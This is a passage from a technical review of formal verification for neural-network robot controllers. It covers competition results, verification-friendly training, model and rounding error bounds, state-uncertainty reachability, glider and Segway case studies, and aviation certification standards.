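The ranking also depends on how many benchmarks a tool supports, because a tool scores nothing on those it does not enter. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered all 25, while nnenum entered twelve and CORA nine. Many of the tasks are unrelated to control. Liao and colleagues criticise the competition for focusing on queries that take only tens of seconds, which has led developers to optimise their tools for easy cases. The α,β-CROWN team does report one improvement that directly concerns robots, a new technique that discards parts of a case and more than halves the problem size and running time when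 verifying neural-network Lyapunov functions.

A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, tests closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, in which CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. All four tools compute sets that enclose the states the robot can reach, and none encodes the network exactly. Most of the benchmarks would rule out the kind of exact method used for leaky ReLU controllers anyway, because their plants are nonlinear and move in continuous time, and several controllers contain sigmoid or tanh units.

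Two benchmarks remained unsolved in their original form:

- **Spacecraft docking.** The craft has to keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from another craft. No tool could prove this, although the simulations suggest that it is true. JuliaReach proved it only after halving the range of initial speeds. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, since the plant and the controller are fairly simple.
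- **Cart with a pole.** The controller has to balance the pole in the middle of a rail. CORA proved this only after shrinking the set of starting states to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors accumulate over hundreds of steps.

Relaxed tools can differ greatly on the same problem. In one benchmark, a quadrotor with twelve state variables must reach a given height and stay near it. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set one-hundredth as wide. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools proved and refuted essentially the same cases, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several of them.

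These results do not include an exact verifier for comparison, so they cannot show whether exact verification would have been slower. Yang and colleagues made a more direct comparison, in which Wu's MIP verifier was faster than α,β-CROWN only on the smallest of four stability problems.

### Training for easier verification

Each neuron that training makes stable over the whole box removes a binary variable and halves the number of sign combinations, so ten more stable neurons reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The number of pieces that actually occur may fall by much less, because many of those combinations were already impossible. The training penalty of Zhang, Gao and colleagues directly targets the number of pieces, and reduced it about tenfold on one spacecraft barrier.

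ARCH-COMP includes a benchmark designed to measure how training affects verification. A robot has to steer around an obstacle and reach a goal. Its two controllers have the same size, two layers of 64 ReLU neurons with a tanh output. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. For the other, training used whole sets of states, so that the controller would respond predictably throughout each set. The tools took the following times to prove that the robot reaches its goal safely:

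| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |

Training made a 180-fold difference for CORA and a sixfold difference for CROWN-Reach. Both controllers have the same number of neurons, so size alone is a poor guide to how hard a controller is to verify. The tools all use relaxations, and Sasaki and colleagues do not report how many neurons became stable, so the benefit for an exact solver could be larger or smaller.

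Training a network to be easy to verify can make it perform worse. Liao and colleagues include an image classifier with 107,496 neurons that was trained this way. α,β-CROWN settled every image in about two seconds, but the network classifies only 29% of the images correctly. The loss can be much smaller. The penalty used by Zhang, Gao and colleagues shrank the drone barrier's certified set by about 6%.

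## Whether a proof about the model holds for the robot

When Dai and colleagues simulated their 3D quadrotor, the Lyapunov function V rose during some flights, although the exact solver had proved that it falls at every step. Both results are correct because they concern different models of the quadrotor. The solver checked V against the plant network, a neural network that approximates the equations of motion, and V always fell along that network's trajectories. The simulation used the original equations.

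The plant network's mean squared error was unusually high for this robot, about 10⁻⁴ compared with about 10⁻⁶ for the pendulum and the planar quadrotor, so a typical error was about ten times as large. A more accurate network would have been too big for the MIP solver. The simulated flights still ended at the hover point. Dai and colleagues add that conventional methods have the same problem, since the V that proves a linear-quadratic regulator stable for a linear approximation of the quadrotor can also rise under the full equations.

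### What a bounded error does to the proof

Suppose that the robot's actual next state is never further than δ from the model's prediction, and that V changes by at most L per unit of distance. The proof about the model then gives

V(actual next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + Lδ.

V is certain to fall only where κV(x) is larger than Lδ, that is, where V(x) > Lδ/κ. With L = 10, δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.1, each step removes a tenth of V, but the model error can add up to 0.1. If V starts at 5, it is at most about 2.4 after ten steps and 1.02 after fifty, but the bound never drops below 1. The proof therefore guarantees that the robot approaches the set where V is at most 1, but not that it reaches the goal.

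Li and colleagues' condition for wind gusts has the same form, with ν = Lδ. The certified sublevel set must therefore extend at least to V = 1, and the model's next state must stay at least δ inside the faces of the verified box. If the certified region is smaller, the proof guarantees nothing about the robot.

If V is at least m times the distance to the goal, the robot ends up within (L/m)(δ/κ) of the goal. L cannot be smaller than m, so with κ = 0.1 the guaranteed distance is at least ten times the one-step error. Shortening the time step hardly helps, because δ and κ shrink roughly in proportion.

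A valid δ must bound the difference between the network and the equations at every state and input in the box. The square root of the mean squared error, which is 0.01 for the 3D quadrotor, does not guarantee this, because a network with an error of 1 at one state in 10,000 and no error anywhere else also has a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴. Proving a bound is itself a verification query. The MIP solver cannot handle it because the equations contain sines and products. A relaxation with splitting could, but for the 3D quadrotor the query has 16 dimensions, twelve for the state and four for the rotors, which is twice as many as in the LiDAR query that took Yang and colleagues 8.9 hours.

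A constant δ is also pessimistic near the goal. Dai and colleagues shift the plant network so that it is exact at the hover point, and its error nearby should therefore be small. If the error is at most η times the distance to the goal, then

V(actual next state) ≤ (1 − κ + Lη/m)V(x),

and V falls all the way to zero as long as η is below κm/L. With κ = 0.1 and L/m = 5, the model may be wrong by up to 2% of the distance to the goal. The 3D quadrotor's model must have exceeded its own limit of this kind at some states, since V rose there. That the craft arrived anyway is an observation from simulation, and the proof does not explain it.

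### An exact proof about a coarse model

Model error is harder to detect than relaxation error. If a relaxation is too loose, the verifier returns "unknown", so the engineers know that they have no proof. But an exact verifier can return "proved" for a property that the robot lacks if the plant model is too coarse, and its output won't show the error. A relaxed proof about the full equations is therefore usually more useful than an exact proof about a network that approximates them, unless somebody has bounded the difference between the two. With a valid bound δ, the exact proof becomes useful again, and the engineers can compare Lδ with the margin that the relaxation would have lost.

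The equations of motion are also only a model, and may leave out air drag, a weak battery or a bent propeller. Dai and colleagues point to racing cars, actuators with friction and soft robots, for which accurate equations are hard to derive but a network can learn from plentiful measurements. For such machines the plant network may be the most accurate model available, in which case an exact proof about it applies to the machine at least as well as a proof about equations would. The network's δ then has to come from measurements, which cover only the states the machine has visited.

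### Rounding in the solver

Even with an exact encoding, the solver's arithmetic is approximate. MIP solvers round after every floating-point operation and accept small violations of the constraints. By default, Gurobi treats a binary variable of 0.00001 as zero. In the big-M encoding, a β of that size raises the upper limit on a neuron's output by (1 − c)u × 0.00001, so a loose upper bound u reduces accuracy as well as speed. For c = 0.1 and u = 1,000, the increase is 0.009.

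This error makes the set of permitted outputs slightly too large, so it can cause a false alarm but not a false proof. A rounding error is worse if it makes the solver wrongly classify a case as having no solution, because the solver then discards any counterexample in that case. Bound propagation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can also produce an invalid bound.

One remedy is to check the solver's result in exact fractions, using certificates like those for discarded cases in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*. Each of those certificates is a list of multipliers that makes the known inequalities add up to a contradiction. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) certifies bounds in the same way, except that the inequalities add up to the bound.

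The toy controller shows how this works. In the case where its second neuron is on the positive piece, the solver found that the thrust correction T = −2w₁ + w₂ is at most 0.5. Four of the inequalities in that case are enough to prove it:

| Multiplier | Inequality |
|---|---|
| ⅓ | y₁ ≤ w₁ |
| 5/3 | 0.1y₁ ≤ w₁ |
| 1 | w₂ ≤ y₂ |
| ½ | h ≤ 1 |

Multiplying and adding gives ½y₁ + w₂ + ½h ≤ 2w₁ + y₂ + ½. Since y₁ = h + 2v and y₂ = h + v, ½y₁ + ½h equals y₂, so these terms cancel, leaving w₂ − 2w₁ ≤ ½. They would not cancel exactly if ⅓ were rounded to 0.333.

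Gokavarapu also proves that an impossible case can always be ruled out with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, no matter how many inequalities the solver has added, where d is the number of variables in the linear program. These variables include the neurons, so for a planar quadrotor d is far larger than the six state variables. A complete proof also needs a list of multipliers for every case in the search tree and a check that the cases cover the whole box. Gokavarapu works through examples with one or two ReLU neurons by hand and reports no implementation, so how much computation the scheme would need on a real controller is unknown.

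### Rounding in the controller

Proofs usually assume that the network computes with real numbers, but the robot's processor rounds. A small robot may use *fixed-point* arithmetic, which stores each value with a set number of binary digits after the point. If the leaky ReLU has a slope of 0.1, which has no finite binary form, the processor multiplies by a slightly different number, and a slope of 1/8 avoids this.

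Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend VerSAILLE, the method based on control envelopes, to cover such errors. They describe control as a game in which Demon chooses the robot's actions and tries to keep it safe, while Angel chooses the errors and the behaviour of the environment. A control envelope is *robust* if Demon can always win with actions the envelope permits.

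An envelope with a correct safety proof may still fail this test. Suppose a robot can only drive towards a wall or stand still, and the envelope permits any speed at which it won't reach the wall before its next decision. This is safe in real arithmetic. But once the robot touches the wall, the only permitted speed is exactly zero, and any positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can keep moving the robot forward until it reaches the wall. If the robot can also reverse, it can correct for the errors, and the envelope becomes robust.

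Teuber and colleagues proved that a controller that can drive this robot in reverse is safe with speed errors of up to 0.25, where the maximum speed is 10. They then used the program Daisy to generate fixed-point code whose rounding error stays within that limit. A 32-bit version had a worst-case error of about 0.000005, far below the limit. A version with at most 17 bits was still safe and needed 30 processor cycles instead of 68.

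They also tested the method on two car-following networks and two aircraft networks for vertical collision avoidance, all with ReLU units:

| Network | Verification with real numbers | Verification with errors | Bits needed at uniform precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 |
| Car, three possible accelerations | 59 s | 1 min | 32 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 |
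| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 |

For the first network, the envelope from earlier work was not robust because its proof assumed that the car brakes with exactly full force, which no real brake does. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved it safe with errors in the relative acceleration of up to 1.0. The other three networks choose from a short list of actions, so a tiny rounding error near the boundary between two actions can change the decision. The verifier has to show that both actions are safe wherever this can happen.

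Generating the fixed-point code took 1.5 to 2 hours per network. Varying the number of bits within a network saved only 2% to 6% of the bits, with little or no gain in speed. The code targets an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, and its running times come from the software that designs those circuits, not from a physical chip. The fixed-point approach to the precision problem has therefore been tested in realistic case studies but not on a machine, and the rational certificates have not been tested in either way.

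For most robots, the controller's rounding is probably a minor part of the total error. With the same L and κ as before, a rounding error of 0.000005 added directly to the next state at each step would keep V from falling below 0.0005, while the model error of 0.01 keeps it from falling below 1.

### When the robot misjudges its state

The error in a robot's state estimate is often larger than any rounding error. An exact query can include this error by giving the controller x + e instead of x, where e is a vector of bounded variables. The constraints remain linear apart from the neurons, although wider ranges may make more neurons unstable. With this error, even a perfect controller can't guarantee that V falls at the goal, since a quadrotor that is hovering at the right height will climb if its height estimate is too low. As with model error, one can prove at most that the robot converges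 to a region around the goal.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses a different method for safety. The method covers the state space with a grid and works backwards from the failures. It assumes the worst error within the limits at each moment and marks every state from which such errors can cause a failure in the given time.

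Lin and colleagues' first example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a short formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 m from the centreline. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and set the error limits to cover a chosen share of them. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds with limits covering up to 99.68% of the errors. When the limits covered 99.7%, the original steering formula was no longer safe, but they found other settings that made it safe.

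The guarantee therefore excludes about one error in 310. One large error wouldn't necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof doesn't rule that out. The limits also come from simulated images, so rain on the lens or a worn centreline could cause larger errors than any in the test set.

The second example is a lunar rover that estimates its position from camera images. In the dark, its assumed position error grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction, until the rover switches on its headlights and resets the error to zero. The controller is a network that imitates a model predictive controller (MPC). α,β-CROWN bounded the network's output at each of 100 million grid points in about half an hour. The network's unsafe region was larger than the MPC's, which Lin and colleagues attribute to imperfect imitation and loose bounds on the network.

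They also tried to find the MPC's unsafe states by random simulation, with 10,000 runs from each grid state, and missed many that the worst-case analysis found. Errors that cause a crash often have to push in the same direction for several seconds, which independent random errors rarely do.

In a simpler comparison with a ReLU controller, the relaxed sets computed by NNV were between 1.9 and 3.2 times as large as the unsafe regions from the grid method. The grid method was also faster. It took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, while NNV took 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. But the grid method becomes impractical in higher dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, a planar quadrotor would need a trillion grid points, not counting those for time. All these results come from simulation.

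### A glider in still air

A controller's surroundings can make the closed loop too complicated to verify, even if the controller is tiny. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies a centimetre-scale drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass. Its controller has only 11 ReLU neurons, which allow at most 2,048 combinations of signs. The researchers trained it to imitate a conventional controller in nine simulated flights.

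The aerodynamics are difficult because lift and drag depend, through a long series of sines, products and smooth transitions, on the angle at which the air meets the wing. The original equations were too complex for CORA to run at all. Kessler and colleagues simplified them by limiting the pitch angle and approximating the angle of the airflow, but they still had to split the starting set to keep the reachable sets from growing exponentially after a few steps.

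The researchers wanted to prove that the drone eventually comes close to a straight descending path and stays there. No available tool could check this directly, because CORA can only analyze behavior over a limited time and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, doesn't handle differential equations. They therefore checked two weaker properties, one about the network alone and one about short flights. They concluded that training for robustness improved the controllers, but that the benefits were "limited in scope and usefulness".

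According to earlier measurements, the model describes the path of real seeds well. However, its equations describe a flat plate falling through still air in two dimensions, whereas these drones are meant to be carried by the wind. To account for the wind, the query would have to include it as a disturbance with a justified limit, which a stronger verifier would not provide.

### A Segway and its software

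A robot's software can differ from the verified model too. In *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, Attala (2023) considers a Segway whose conventional balancing controller is replaced by a ReLU network. Attala starts from a design of the software in RoboChart, a graphical language for robot programs, and aims to prove that the network's command never differs from the old controller's by more than a chosen tolerance, and that this guarantee also holds for the software as a whole.

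The proof uses Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to reduce the argument about the software to conditions on the network, which Marabou then checks. The old controller's command is a weighted sum of the tilt error and its rate of change, so the method divides the range of these two inputs into cells and compares the network with fixed values in each cell. Smaller cells give a tighter comparison but require more queries. If a query fails, Marabou returns a counterexample for retraining.

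Such a proof doesn't show that the Segway stays upright. That also requires a proof that the old controller keeps it upright even when each command is off by up to the tolerance. Schwan and colleagues had such a guarantee for their power converter, because they compared the network with a controller designed to tolerate disturbances. The method also covers only controllers without memory. If a second network stays within the tolerance of the first, it may differ from the original controller by up to twice the tolerance. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Cavalcanti, Foster and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the approach for software in which one or more controllers are networks.

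A proof about the design applies to the code on the robot only if the design was translated into that code correctly. RoboStar, the research group at York that develops RoboChart, reports that the simulator it used did not support the Segway's hardware, so the group had to rewrite the control code from scratch in another language. The design, the simulation and the deployed code are therefore three separate descriptions of the same controller.

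Hardware tests can reveal such mismatches, but few of the certified controllers have been tested on hardware. Schwan and colleagues ran theirs on an inexpensive chip, and Shen and Chou tested their planner on real robots, although their guarantees extend only a few steps ahead. Dai and colleagues tested all their controllers in simulation.

### What a certifier needs from a proof

In aviation, DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to the software standard DO-178C, requires applicants to justify that their method is sound, but not that it is complete. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises this supplement, which was written for conventional software. For neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, sets out how to use formal methods to assess robustness. Robustness concerns how a network responds to changes in its input, so such an assessment would not by itself show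 that a closed loop is stable.

This emphasis makes sense for a regulator, because an incomplete verifier that returns "unknown" leaves the applicant without evidence, which delays the robot but endangers nobody. A regulator could therefore, in principle, accept a relaxation with splitting on the same terms as a MIP solver, and either would have to account for its rounding errors.

DO-333 also requires applicants to state and justify every assumption behind a proof. For a learned robot controller, these assumptions would include limits on model error, sensor error and wind strength, none of which a verifier can justify.
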